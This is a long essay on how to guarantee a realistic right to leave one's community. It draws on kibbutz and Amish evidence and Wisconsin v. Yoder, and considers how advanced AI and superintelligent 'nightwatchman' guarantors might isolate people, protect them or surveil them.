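Israel's kibbutzim are communities that traditionally shared income equally and owned property in common. The economist Ran Abramitzky put their number at 268, with about 120,000 members, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 78*. They are a useful test because their members could leave and join the surrounding economy. In Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, Abramitzky described what members can take when they leave: "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house".

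In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2008) assembled new data on the kibbutzim and used a financial crisis of the late 1980s that hurt some of them much more than others. He could therefore study communities with similar principles whose wealth diverged for reasons that had little to do with any one member's wish to leave. He found that productive members were the most likely to leave, and that fewer people left the wealthier kibbutzim, which were better able to maintain a high degree of equality.

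Both results fit the example above. As Abramitzky explains in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*, members with high ability can earn more outside than an equal share gives them, but they lose their part of the common wealth if they leave. He calls this wealth a lock-in device. Without it, a kibbutz would have lost more of the skilled members whose work helped to support the others.

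Letting leavers take everything with them gives a dissenter the means to escape, but it also makes it easier for a gifted engineer to stop supporting her less productive neighbours. A community that shares equally might therefore need to keep something back. How much would depend on how much of its shared income comes from members' work. If most of it came from machines and land, an engineer's departure would cost the others much less than it cost a kibbutz in 1985.

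The study does not isolate the effect of forfeiture. Members of a rich kibbutz have a better life as well as more to lose by leaving, so they may have stayed because they liked living there, not because they feared the loss. Comparing equally wealthy kibbutzim with different rules about what leavers may take would help separate the two effects. The kibbutzim were also unusual in that they put applicants through long trial periods, and many of their founders were young idealists who had chosen communal life.

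Even so, the right to leave seems to have mattered in the kibbutzim. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, argues that it helped to limit abuses of power, as did the communities' modest size, and notes that most kibbutzim eventually gave up equal pay and the ban on private property. Departures may therefore have disciplined the kibbutzim by changing the principle that made them distinctive. The engineer would probably view that change more favourably than the neighbour who had relied on her income.

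### How seldom people leave

Alexander doubted that exit would do as much as its admirers hope. In a passage quoted in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, he observes that few Americans use the exit options they already have. A passport is fairly cheap, and Canada is close, prosperous and mostly English-speaking, with policies that many Americans say they prefer. Yet almost nobody moves there for political reasons. Moving between states is even easier, and they differ on taxes, schools, crime and guns, but he found little political migration apart from the Free State Project, a small campaign to bring libertarians to New Hampshire. The states also did not seem to be changing their policies to attract people.

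These observations aren't backed by migration figures, and they have more than one possible explanation. Someone who values life in Canada at 100 and life in Ohio at 85 will stay in Ohio if she values avoiding the move at 20. Her decision may be sensible even if she complains every day. When conditions were much worse, as they were for Jews in Eastern Europe and black families in the American South, people left in very large numbers. The American evidence is therefore compatible with the idea that being able to leave protects people against severe oppression, but it gives much less reason to expect people to leave over an unfair inheritance rule or a bad school.

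Alexander thinks the people who can leave their countries in practice are very poor refugees with nothing to lose and very rich people who can live anywhere. Portable shares would help most of those in between, who have a house and savings they cannot easily replace. The shares would do less to make up for losing the jobs, friends and relatives he also mentions. A designer should expect most people to put up with a fair amount of mistreatment before they leave, even if leaving costs them no money.

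### A tax on people who leave

Some people might leave to avoid paying for benefits they have already received. Alexander imagines a community that taxes itself heavily to give children an excellent education. Parents move in while their children are at school, then return to a place with low taxes. If enough families do this, the community cannot afford its schools. He suggests that UniGov, his common government, could charge such families higher taxes in their new homes and send the money to the community they left.

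He recognises that this might force the unhappy daughter in his example to subsidise the people who oppressed her. His alternative is for UniGov to keep the money, so that the tax only discourages people from moving in bad faith. The daughter would still have to pay, though no longer to her oppressors. The schools would lose the money the tax was meant to raise for them, and UniGov would gain an income from departures, which it should have no interest in encouraging or preventing.

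The tax would also weaken the restraint on rulers. If it costs the woman in the earlier example 10, she leaves only when life inside falls below 80, rather than 90. UniGov could exempt people with good reasons to leave, but it would then have to judge their motives, and a family may leave because of both high taxes and cruel neighbours.

Governments have used similar arguments to keep people in. In 1972 the Soviet Union began requiring emigrants with higher education to repay the state for the cost of their studies. The charge fell heavily on Jews who wanted to leave, and many could not pay it. The government stopped collecting it the following year, after protests abroad. Because education does cost money, such a tax is easy to defend in public even when its purpose is to stop people from leaving.

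A safer version would be a charge that newcomers accept on arrival, with a limit known in advance. Suppose a child's schooling costs 0.3 units and each family pays 0.02 a year towards it. A family that leaves after ten years has paid 0.2 and owes 0.1, and after fifteen years it owes nothing. The community recovers its costs from the parents who chose to use its schools, and nobody has to guess why they left. Their daughter should owe nothing when she leaves, because she did not choose the school or agree to pay for it.

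## Children and adults raised to stay

A ten-year-old who has a share of the world's resources and can travel anywhere for free still learns nearly everything she knows about where she might go from her parents. The best-known court case about this problem concerned one or two years of high school.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

In the late 1960s, Wisconsin required children to attend school until they turned sixteen. Three fathers in Green County, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, and a county court fined each father five dollars. The men were Amish, members of a Christian group that lives apart from modern society, mostly farms for a living, and does without cars and television. Their case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

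The Amish accepted eight grades of elementary school because they wanted their children to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders when necessary. They objected to high school because it encouraged competition and worldly success. It also took children away from home in the years when they would otherwise learn farm work and prepare for adult baptism, the vow by which a young person joins the church. The fathers believed that sending their children to high school would endanger the whole family's salvation. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy Amish communities in the United States.

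The Court ruled for the fathers. It held that a state may override a religious practice only for an interest of the highest order, and that Wisconsin had not shown that one or two more years of school would do much for children who were learning a trade at home. The state argued that some of them would leave the Amish and be badly prepared for life elsewhere. The majority called this speculative, because it had seen no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members and it thought hard-working farm children would find jobs. Justice White joined the majority but saw evidence that many children did leave. He pointed out that some might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, but he thought eight years of school left them able to learn more later.

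Justice Douglas dissented in part, because the other justices had weighed the interests of only the parents and the state. He wrote that "the future of the student, not the future of the parents" was at risk. He wanted courts to hear any child mature enough to have a view before excusing the parents from the law. Yoder's daughter Frieda, who was fifteen, had testified that she left school because of her own religion, so Douglas agreed with the ruling for her father. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views, so Douglas wanted new hearings for them. He added that asking every Amish child of school age in Wisconsin would be feasible, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256.

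The majority replied that the children were not parties to the case, and left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school against her parents' wishes. It also warned that a state that requires two more years of school to keep a child's options open will itself largely determine her religious future. This is a serious problem for any guarantor, because it has no neutral upbringing to offer instead.

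A hearing of the kind Douglas wanted helps a child who already disagrees with her parents. Frieda testified at her father's trial, where a fifteen-year-old would find it hard to contradict him. But even if she was sincere, she had learnt her faith through the upbringing that the state wanted to supplement.

### Why most Amish stay

Steven Mazie's *Consenting Adults?* (2005) describes *rumspringa*, a period starting at sixteen when the Amish church releases young people from its rules for a year or more. They can try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to join. About 85 per cent of people born Amish remain, according to the demographer Cory Anderson in an interview with Penn State, and even fewer seem to have left recently. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* gives a similar figure for the young people who join the church.

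Erraticus' *How to Keep Jews Jewish by Being More Like the Amish* (2016) argues that people are happier with a life they feel they have chosen, so a church that lets its young people sample the alternatives is more likely to keep them. This may be part of the explanation, but the proportion of Amish who stay has changed a great deal within living memory, even though the Amish have baptised only adults for centuries. Greksa and Korbin's *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (2002) used a 1993 directory to trace what had become of the adult children of one settlement in north-east Ohio.

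| Born | Men who had left the Amish | Women who had left the Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The Yoder ruling may have helped to keep the youngest group, who turned fourteen in or after the year it was made, but the decline in leaving had begun decades earlier. This decline is surprising because contact with outsiders was increasing. Between 1973 and 1993, the proportion of the settlement's household heads who farmed fell from 31 to 17 per cent, and many men took factory jobs alongside non-Amish workers. Greksa and Korbin suggest that life outside had changed so much faster than Amish life that the two became easier to tell apart, and that more contact may have helped young people to judge both.

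MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that the more traditional Amish families lose fewer than 6 per cent of their children, while the most progressive lose about half. In it, the sociologist Donald Kraybill explains that traditional families tend to live in secluded places, and that their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Children of progressive families already live much like members of related churches that allow cars, so leaving is a smaller change for them.

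These two accounts differ on whether contact makes people leave, but in both, people stay when life outside is very different from their own. A young woman who stays may have compared the two ways of life and preferred her own, or she may have found life outside too strange to try. The figures do not show which.

Evidence about siblings suggests that people are more likely to leave if they know someone outside. Greksa and Korbin found that at least one younger sibling left in 15 per cent of Amish families where the first-born child stayed, and in 60 per cent of those where the first-born left. The difference may arise because some parents are worse at passing on their values. But a brother who has settled elsewhere can also show his sister what leaving is like. If that explains even part of the difference, some people who stay would have left if they had known someone who had.

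About six in seven people born Amish stay, but outsiders hardly ever join. Amish America's *Study* reports that Anderson and his colleague Stephanie Thiehoff could find only 154 converts in nearly a century. The contrast is not quite fair, because the Amish do not seek converts, and newcomers have to learn a new way of life without relatives to help them. Still, the gap is so large that upbringing must have a much greater effect than any comparison of ways of life that people make at eighteen. This is also true of outsiders, most of whom have never seriously considered becoming Amish.

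A post on the economics blog Econlib (2010) argues that Amish women are as free as other American women, despite intense pressure to stay, because leaving is legal. It regards threatening women with violence to keep them in as a terrible crime. The distinction between pressure and threats of violence is important, but it does not help decide what a guarantor owes a child, who cannot use her legal freedom until other people have spent years shaping what she wants.

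### A homeschool in the year 3000

Amish isolation is incomplete, because young Amish people meet outsiders at work and often know somebody who has left. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that AI could make isolation complete and permanent. He pictured Christian parents in the year 3000 who still homeschool their children together and teach them that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

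Shlegeris sets aside the worst dangers of AI to look at this one. He assumes that AIs do what people want, that no small group seizes power, and that everyone has enough to live on. He also assumes that something like today's norms continues, with governments neither requiring every AI to show people other views nor giving people complete freedom to shut those views out.

In this world, contact with outsiders becomes more dangerous. AIs can test provocative ideas and addictive entertainment much faster than human writers can. They also make it worthwhile to manipulate ordinary people with the care that swindlers now reserve for the rich. A flirtatious stranger might be following a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing. Parents would therefore have good reason to protect their children from such contact, so a guarantor could not treat every closed border as a sign of oppression.

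Isolating children also becomes much easier. Strict parents today have to check every book and website, and often settle for inferior substitutes. An AI could write thousands of gripping novels that fit the parents' beliefs, teach their daughter advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message she receives. At present, a child raised this way may later struggle to find a good job because she lacks the qualifications and social knowledge. If nobody needs a job, parents lose one of their main reasons to compromise.

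Communities now change partly because old people die and younger ones, who have met other ideas, replace them. If medicine can prevent ageing, the elders who set a church's rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025.

Some of Shlegeris's friends expect believers to open up once they have time to reflect. He thinks these friends assume everyone values truth as highly as they do. He believes most people care more about the beliefs central to their identity than about believing whatever a wiser version of themselves would believe. If an AI tells a devout Christian that her faith is unfounded, she will probably look for another AI. He offers no survey or experiment to support this. Even in his own example of a pastor who asks an AI how to keep his congregation faithful, only some members follow its advice.

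In the discussion that followed, one critic predicted that nobody would sell an AI that kept its user from ever talking to an honest one. The critic thought that most believers would eventually, perhaps out of curiosity, meet an AI that cared about them, and that it would find a way to help those in a bad situation. The reply was that a family has no simple way to admit honest AIs and exclude predatory ones. If it sensibly lets its own AI watch over every conversation with a stranger, that AI can keep out honest AIs too.

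Other critics expected the companies that build AIs, or governments, to forbid such uses. One participant thought the rules companies had already published would let Christian parents use an AI to teach their children that the Earth is 6,000 years old, but still expected better rules if the problem became serious. Defenders of the scenario answered that companies would compete for customers who want an AI that agrees with them. They also thought it illiberal to prescribe how people reflect on their beliefs.

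That last argument is much stronger for adults than for children. A woman who buys an AI that protects her faith has made a free choice, and she can change her mind. Her daughter uses the AI her mother chose, and it may have taught her never to try another.

### Whose informed wishes count

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is home to a small group of people who drive away visitors. In another online discussion, an essayist who wrote in defence of ordinary life proposed a moral right to normality, which would make it wrong to drop iPhones on the island. The essayist was unsure how long to leave the islanders alone, and considered both the time they would have survived without help and the 100 trillion years until the last stars go out.

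One participant argued that only individual islanders matter morally, not their culture. Each islander should have enough information to choose how to live, though at present nobody can inform them without disrupting their lives. Another participant thought information would not be enough, because someone choosing between dying at eighty and living indefinitely needs an education to understand the choice.

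A third participant asked at what age to measure a person's informed wishes. The participant guessed that a newborn, if the idea applies to her at all, would almost always want the advantages of the outside world, while an adult islander rarely would. The adult would also not want outsiders to take every child off the island.

The two answers differ because a newborn has no language, faith or friends to lose. To work out what she would want if she knew more, somebody has to decide what to teach her, so the result depends mainly on the teacher. Yudkowsky's six-month-old, whose mind contains no intention of growing up, presents a similar difficulty. An adult has real wishes to start from, but they come from the upbringing in question. Following the newborn's answer will leave the island with no children, while following the adult's may mean the island never changes, because every newborn grows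 up to be such an adult.

Choosing an age in between does not solve the problem, since a child's wishes grow closer to her parents' with every year she spends among them. It is better not to let her wishes at one age settle the rest of her life. A child who stays loses some years, but if she learns about the outside at thirty and is free to go, she can still spend most of her life elsewhere, whereas she could never fully get back the language and family she would lose by being taken away at birth. Medicine that prevents ageing keeps the elders in power, but it also strengthens this argument, because thirty years are only 3 per cent of a thousand-year life. All this depends on her learning about the outside, which might never happen in Shlegeris's scenario.

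Another participant suggested that a good future should let anyone keep their old life, and should therefore allow Christian homeschools. The objection was that the pupils should keep the right to learn facts that contradict their parents' beliefs. Both demands are reasonable, and they conflict only if such a school cannot survive once its pupils know those facts.

### Adults whose wishes fit their situation

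Adults can also come to want only what they can have. The philosopher Jon Elster called this *adaptive preference formation* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman whose community bars her from studying may stop wanting to study without noticing that the ban is the reason.

It would be a mistake to discount every wish with such a history. People usually love the language they grew up with because they grew up with it, and few would call that love suspect. A more revealing test is whether a wish survives when the alternatives improve. According to Greksa and Korbin, factory work was once grounds for excommunication in the Ohio settlement. After the church accepted it, many families apparently chose wage labour near their relatives over a farm in a new settlement. Scarce land was part of the reason, but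 farming had clearly mattered less to them than an observer might have concluded when the church forbade factory work.

A guarantor can rarely run such a test on one person's whole way of life. Suppose 95 of a sealed community's 100 young adults stay, but only 70 would stay if they knew the outside well and could leave without penalty. The other 25 stay because of what they fear or have never learnt, yet all 95 give the same answer when asked. If the guarantor believes all 95, it fails those 25, but if it moves all 95, it uproots the 70 who would have stayed anyway.

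People whom a community has designed to stay are a harder case. Ramsahoye expects that states with advanced AI could eventually make members whose values suit the community from the start, so it would not need to lock them in. Unlike the woman who gave up on studying, such a person has no earlier or suppressed wish that better information could bring back. Measuring her wishes at birth would not help either, because her makers determined those too. She would also satisfy Roko's rule that nobody may create a mind unless it enthusiastically consents to existing.

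If a person designed to want to stay has a good life, it is hard to explain how her makers have wronged her. But they or their successors may treat her badly later, and neither she nor anyone like her will want to leave. A rule could require makers to ensure that every new person is capable of wanting to leave if the community begins to harm her. The community could object that people naturally have attachments that survive bad treatment, such as a mother's love for a violent son, but nobody designed that love to benefit the people who run the community. Enforcing the rule would mean inspecting minds before their makers finish them, because a person made in breach of it would not want help afterwards.

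### Four remedies for one child

Suppose a ten-year-old called Hannah lives in a community like the one Shlegeris imagines. One AI teaches her, another reads her messages, and everyone she has met believes the outside world is wicked. She may already have doubts, or she may never have thought to question what she is taught.

Under Alexander's UniGov, a child raised to stay in her community would have compulsory lessons about other communities. If she already has doubts, learning that she can leave and where to go may be enough. If she has none, she may hear the lesson as a description of hell, especially if her tutor has prepared her for it. Shlegeris's pastor receives advice that includes a curriculum for making young people resistant to doubt.

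Hannah's parents would object, as the Amish did, that hostile teachers would influence her just when she is learning to belong. The Amish accept basic schooling but prefer to run their own elementary schools, which suggests a compromise. UniGov could decide what every child must know and test it, while each community chose the teachers. The required lessons could be modest. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy*, which concerns religion in public schools, argues that education does not have to make children choose all their beliefs rationally. It could aim to make them reasonably able to leave if belonging becomes too painful.

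Spending time outside her community when she reaches adulthood would let Hannah meet people she has only heard about. She will not ask to go if the stay is voluntary and she has no doubts. If it is compulsory, her community will call it abduction and argue that a year among AIs designed to win people over is not a fair test of her faith. UniGov could partly address the second objection by sending her somewhere that restricts such manipulation, perhaps its deliberately bland capital. She would also need to be out of her parents' sight, since Amish parents closely monitor their daughters even during rumspringa, according to Econlib.

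Mazie thinks rumspringa shows that both sides of the debate about exit are wrong. People who would simply tolerate closed communities greatly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, and people who want to promote autonomy do not see how much intervention it would take to provide one. One feature of the Amish practice is still worth copying. An Amish person who leaves before baptism loses some contact with family and friends, but someone who leaves afterwards faces excommunication and shunning. If every community had to wait for an adult vow before imposing such penalties, Hannah would lose much less by spending her year away and deciding not to return.

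Regular private interviews would extend Douglas's proposal to every child. If Hannah has doubts, an interview would help her greatly, because she could tell the interviewer what she dares not tell her parents. If she has none, she will say she is happy, and the interviewer will learn about as much as the court learnt from Frieda Yoder. Questions about facts would reveal more, such as whether Hannah can describe another community, what she thinks would happen to her there, and whether her parents would still speak to her.

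Hannah's parents could reasonably complain that a stranger who asks a child every year whether she wants to leave is teaching her that she ought to consider it. This is a good reason to save that question for older children and ask younger ones only what they know and how people treat them. Sigal Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, would go further and direct policy at adults instead of children. She wants to combine basic rights of exit with paths into general society. One such path would be schooling for adults who leave, which communities would accept more easily than lessons for their children. Schooling would help Hannah at twenty-five if she had already decided to leave, but it would do little to make her consider leaving.

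The remaining remedy is to act on what Hannah would want if she knew more. Only this remedy could identify her as one of the 25 young people who would leave with better information, even if she had never expressed a doubt. It is also the remedy her community has most reason to fear, because an outside power could take her away while she begged to stay. The community would point out that the prediction depends on which facts and teachers the outsiders imagine for her, and that nobody in the community can check it.

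It is safer to use such a prediction to decide what Hannah should hear than to justify moving her. If it suggests that she would leave, an interviewer could tell her more about other places, introduce her to someone who grew up as she did and left, and return sooner than planned. If she still wants to stay after that, she should stay, and the interviews should continue.

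## A superintelligence as the enforcer of exit

An interviewer can help Hannah only if the AI that reads her messages has not already coached her. A human official could hardly find out whether it had, but a guarantor more capable than any AI her community owns could. It could also respond to every request to leave the same day. Writers on advanced AI have mostly imagined such a power preventing war and theft between distant settlements, rather than protecting the right to leave.

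### A watchman on every ship

AI 2040's supplement on space governance bans slavery and torture and protects the property of everyone who owns a galaxy. Forethought quotes its suggestion that, for enforcement, every probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence. Its task would be to stop the settlers from sending out their own probes to seize other people's property.

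Forethought developed the suggestion a month later. It proposed a watchman in every settlement mainly because of the distances involved. If an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours may need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would rather strengthen its own defences. The watchman would therefore travel with the first settlers and remain stronger than anyone else in their star system. It would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligence, and no ship could leave without a copy on board. It would require settlers to respect property and forbid them to risk destroying the universe or to create astronomical amounts of suffering. They could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

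None of this helps Hannah, because Forethought uses "astronomical suffering" to mean something many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, and a settlement that traps a few hundred unhappy people falls far below that. Still, a power that controls every departure could carry passengers who want to leave as easily as it could keep everyone in.

AI 2040's bans come closer to a right of exit because they protect individuals. A ban on slavery presumably stops anyone from holding a woman by force and making her work. But the scenario does not specify a right to leave, as a participant in the online discussion pointed out. The participant thought that someone might add one, and that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. The supplement says that superintelligences may have to reflect for some time before they can say exactly what the existing ban on torture covers, and asks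 whether it matters that a painful experience was necessary for a very good life. A harsh initiation that most members later value would be hard to classify.

In the scenario Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A*, aligned AIs take over the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes final control of nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide policy. If a ruler attempts a coup, the AI that controls the missiles refuses to launch them. Refusing to fire on a ship full of people leaving belongs to the same layer. But deciding whether Hannah's school has prepared her to leave looks much more like policy, and an AI that guaranteed a realistic exit would have to do both.

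### A galaxy without AI

The LessWrong author kh proposes a different guarantee in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*. "Fooming" is slang for an AI's runaway self-improvement, and AGI means artificial general intelligence. Under the proposal, anyone who lets an AI foom should ensure that every person now alive can move to a galaxy with no advanced AI except one that enforces the ban and otherwise stays out of human life. Settlers would wake on a planet as much like the Earth before AGI as possible, with similar institutions.

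Nothing outside could affect this galaxy, and its inhabitants probably could not see out. If they began torturing on a vast scale, or were about to kill themselves with engineered germs, nobody would intervene. kh estimates that there are around ten reachable galaxies for every living person, so one galaxy for all the people who want this life is a modest request.

The proposal guarantees that people can leave once, but then prevents them from leaving again. A daughter born in the place they moved to could not ask outsiders for help, and the AI that could help her would be under orders not to. This restriction would suit strict parents who want to keep their children from leaving. Some of kh's optional variations would soften it. In one, people could split into two copies, with one staying in the world with AI, but the copy who moved could still not change her mind. In another, AIs could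 revive people somewhere else after they die, so Hannah could leave at the end of her life.

One commenter feared that humanity would lose its unity by splitting into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person could tolerate. This worry applies less to the basic version, in which everyone who wants to avoid AI shares one galaxy. kh does not expect any of this to happen, and puts the chance that people now alive will each control a substantial share of the universe below 1 per cent. The request is partly meant to make developers ask whether they could trust their AI with a precise, humane task for trillions of years.

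### Hannah at twenty

Suppose Hannah is now twenty, and there is a guarantor that is honest, well supplied and stronger than her community's AIs. The table shows what this guarantor could do about each of the six conditions for a realistic right of exit.

| Condition | What the guarantor removes | What it only reduces | What it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Locked doors and leaders' vetoes | The risk that she can never return | A vow she still believes in |
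| Knowledge | Ignorance of her rights and of other places | Distrust of what outsiders tell her | Not knowing how leaving will change her |
| Means | The cost of moving and starting again | The loss of a trade or position | The loss of the particular place she grew up in |
| A destination | Having nowhere to live | Loneliness among strangers | The absence of people who prefer to stay |
| Safety from reprisals | Violence and confiscation | Shunning on leaders' orders | Relatives who choose to shun her |
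| A will able to form | Drugs and direct tampering with her mind | Lies and one-sided teaching | Love, faith and desires her makers designed |

Permission is the easiest barrier for the guarantor to remove. It could accept a request that Hannah makes anywhere, even aloud in her kitchen, and end her membership at once, without the council vote that Santa Clara requires. It could also open a locked gate without hurting anyone. Letting her come back is harder, because the guarantor would have to overrule the people who live there. If she has promised God to stay, no outside power can make her feel released from that promise.

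Her family's AI can keep ordinary messages from her, but the guarantor could ensure that a plain account of her rights reaches her unaltered. She may not believe it. Her tutor has warned her that outsiders lie, and she has some reason to be wary of a speaker much cleverer than she is, whose claims she cannot check. A cousin who left ten years ago might be more convincing, but even the cousin could not tell her what losing her own faith would be like.

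A guarantor can help most with the financial costs of leaving. It could advance Hannah her share and move her anywhere nearby for free. But if she leads the singing at every wedding, by leaving she loses a position that no payment can restore.

The guarantor could also build Hannah a house in a place that has to admit her. Forethought's watchmen would enforce voluntary contracts between star systems, and two communities could use such a contract to promise each other's leavers a home. Hannah might still lack company there, but a trusted guarantor could help her leave with others. Suppose thirty people in her community would each leave if at least twenty others did, but all thirty stay because none of them dares to ask around. The guarantor could take their requests in confidence and tell them once there were enough, and they could found a village where people still speak their language. The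 guarantor could not bring along relatives who want to stay, such as a mother who is content where she is.

Governments usually punish violence after it happens, but a guarantor that protected Hannah's sister could prevent it. The guarantor would not need to burn anyone's city, as UniGov threatens to do. It could also cancel any order to shun Hannah, so that relatives who want to write to her could do so safely, though those who agree with the order still wouldn't write. If Hannah had children, the guarantor could prevent her community from using them to hold her, but it would have to decide whether they grow up inside the community or outside it.

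The guarantor can do least to protect the will to leave. It could detect a drug or a direct change to Hannah's brain. kh would go further and reverse earlier manipulation as far as possible before asking people what they want, ideally by consulting the person as she was before AGI. This might work for someone whom an AI deceived last year. But Hannah's upbringing formed every earlier version of her, so there is no independent one to consult.

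Participants in the AI 2040 discussion suggested milder rules. One would bar people from making a permanent commitment without some awareness of what it rules out. Another would require a warning whenever a person would certainly wish, later, that they had received one. Either might protect a young woman who is about to tell her AI to keep her faithful forever. The warning rule would not help someone designed to want to stay, because she would never wish she had been warned. If Hannah stays at home because she loves her parents, the guarantor has no restriction to remove.

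### Land for people who leave

The thirty leavers need land, and none is free once people have divided up everything. AI 2040's staged release would leave much of space unassigned for a long time. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* offers another version, in which people would now allocate only what lies within 1,000 light years. A later competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light years.

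*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal by an alignment researcher, would have an AI block premature claims to space. Its example is a hypothetical treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other powers Canada and receives the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. The signatories would not have represented later generations or known how much they were giving up.

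Either plan would preserve Locke's empty places, but most of them would be too far away. Someone leaving Earth would have to travel for at least a thousand years to reach the second shell. She needs a reserve near her old home, so every star system would have to set aside some land.

The guarantor's reserve of empty land need not shrink if a leaver's old settlement gives up as much land as she receives. Suppose the reserve holds 50 units and each leaver receives 1. After fifty departures it still holds 50 units, whereas without the exchange it would be empty. But a settlement will offer its worst land, or a plot in the middle of its waterworks that no outsider can use, so the guarantor might have to accept energy or materials instead and run down its stock of land. It would also have to defend the empty land against neighbours who have outgrown their own, so that it remains available to people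 who have not yet asked to leave.

### Distances that no guarantor can shorten

A superintelligence cannot carry anyone faster than light. The table assumes a ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light and ignores the time it needs to speed up and slow down. Less time passes for the traveller than for the people at home.

| Journey | Distance in light years | Time that passes at home | Time that passes on board |
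|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest star | 4.2 | 4.3 years | 7 months |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 | 101,000 years | 14,000 years |
| To the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 360,000 years |
| To the Virgo cluster of galaxies | 54 million | 55 million years | 8 million years |

Hannah could sleep on the way, if medicine allows it. But her latest news of a community in Andromeda will be 2.5 million years old when she leaves and 5 million years out of date when she arrives. The tolerant town she chose may have become strict or been abandoned by then. At such distances, even an honest guarantor can't tell her what she will find.

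The expansion of the universe also limits how far away someone can settle and still be able to return, however long she is willing to travel. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a traveller who leaves today at almost the speed of light can reach only those that are now within about 16 billion light years. Call this distance *H*, and measure all other distances as they are today. Someone who travels to a galaxy at distance *d* can go only *H − d* further after she arrives. Coming home means covering *d* again, so she can return only if *d* is no more than *H*/2, or about 8 billion light years.

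If galaxies are spread fairly evenly, nobody can return from seven-eighths of those within reach, about 17.5 billion out of 20 billion, because a sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume. Two groups that travel 6 billion light years in opposite directions end up 12 billion light years apart with only 10 billion light years of possible travel left, so no member of one can ever join the other. *H* also shrinks by about a light year for every year that people wait.

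kh would use this limit as a wall, by placing the galaxy without AI so far away that its people could never see anyone else. Forethought suggests that watchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have lost contact, since a disaster in one could then no longer spread to others. It accepts that this would not prevent suffering. For anyone who relies on a right to leave, the timing is particularly bad, because the local watchman would shut down just when no other help could ever arrive.

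Gravity holds the Milky Way and Andromeda together, so the expansion of the universe will not separate people who stay in them. The Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars, about twelve for each person alive today. Most communities could therefore have a great deal of room and still be within reach of one another, though a journey across the galaxy would take far longer than recorded history. People who want as many resources as possible will still want to go farther. A designer could allow this on condition that every one-way expedition includes several independent communities, spare land and a guarantor that stays switched on. Their descendants would then have somewhere to go if they wanted to leave, though few places to choose from.

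### What the guarantor would have to see

Forethought expects its watchman to need fairly extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial facility in a star system, to detect superweapons and unauthorised ships. Forethought hopes the watchman won't have to monitor people individually. The watchman in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would prevent invasions and large biological attacks but leave single murders to national governments.

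Coercion inside a family can be hard to detect. A father can threaten his daughter in one sentence at dinner, without any equipment that an inspector could find. A guarantor of the right to leave must either wait until someone asks for help or listen to private conversations.

Waiting for people to ask for help is less intrusive, and works for those who know they are being threatened and can ask safely. Regular private interviews would also reach some who are afraid to ask. Listening would find more, but even an accurate listener would often be wrong about the people it flagged, because most people are not under threat. Suppose 100 of a community's 100,000 adults are being coerced. A system that recognises 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else would flag 99 victims and 999 other people, so only about one flagged person in eleven would be a victim. If it wrongly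 flagged only one in 10,000 of the others, there would be about ten false alarms, and roughly nine in ten flagged people would be victims.

A superintelligence might achieve the second result where everyone agrees on what coercion is, but how it responds to an alarm still matters. A false alarm that leads only to a private conversation causes an awkward hour, while one that leads to a rescue takes a contented person from her home.

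Forethought points to *structured transparency*, which means designing systems to reveal only the information their task requires. An AI might listen to a household and report only that someone has asked to leave and another person is stopping her. This would protect families from gossip and from officials looking for dissidents. It would not satisfy a community like the Amish, who try to keep much of modern technology out of their homes, because the AI's presence would change their way of life even if it never reported anything. Forethought says that extensive surveillance may be incompatible with some ideas of freedom and privacy.

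### Persuading someone to stay

In Shlegeris's example of a sealed family, the guarantor could hear every word and still not know what to forbid. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal raised the same difficulty about countries. A superintelligence working for the United States or China might try to disrupt the other country's culture. A watchman could prevent this, but legitimate and illegitimate influence are hard to tell apart, and a slightly wrong definition of legitimate influence might last a very long time.

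A familiar test for a threat is whether the speaker proposes to make someone worse off than she would otherwise be. If Hannah's father says he will hurt her sister unless Hannah stays, he is threatening Hannah. If he offers her a house in return for staying, he is not. If he says he will take back the house she lives in, whether that is a threat depends on whose house it is. If her mother says that people who leave go to hell, and believes it, she is giving a warning, although it can frighten Hannah more than any threat.

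AI makes the line harder to draw. Hannah's parents could have an AI test ten thousand versions of a loving letter on a simulation of her and send the one most likely to keep her at home. Every sentence in the letter might be true, and a ban on threats would not cover it. But a rule could forbid people to use AI to search for whatever will make a particular person stay. The guarantor could enforce this rule by checking what the parents told the AI to do. Forethought already wants its watchman to audit how settlers use computers, and checking instructions to an AI would be easier than judging what a mother means when she talks to her daughter. The rule should also bind the guarantor, because it chooses which facts about the outside to show Hannah and is a better persuader than her parents' AI.

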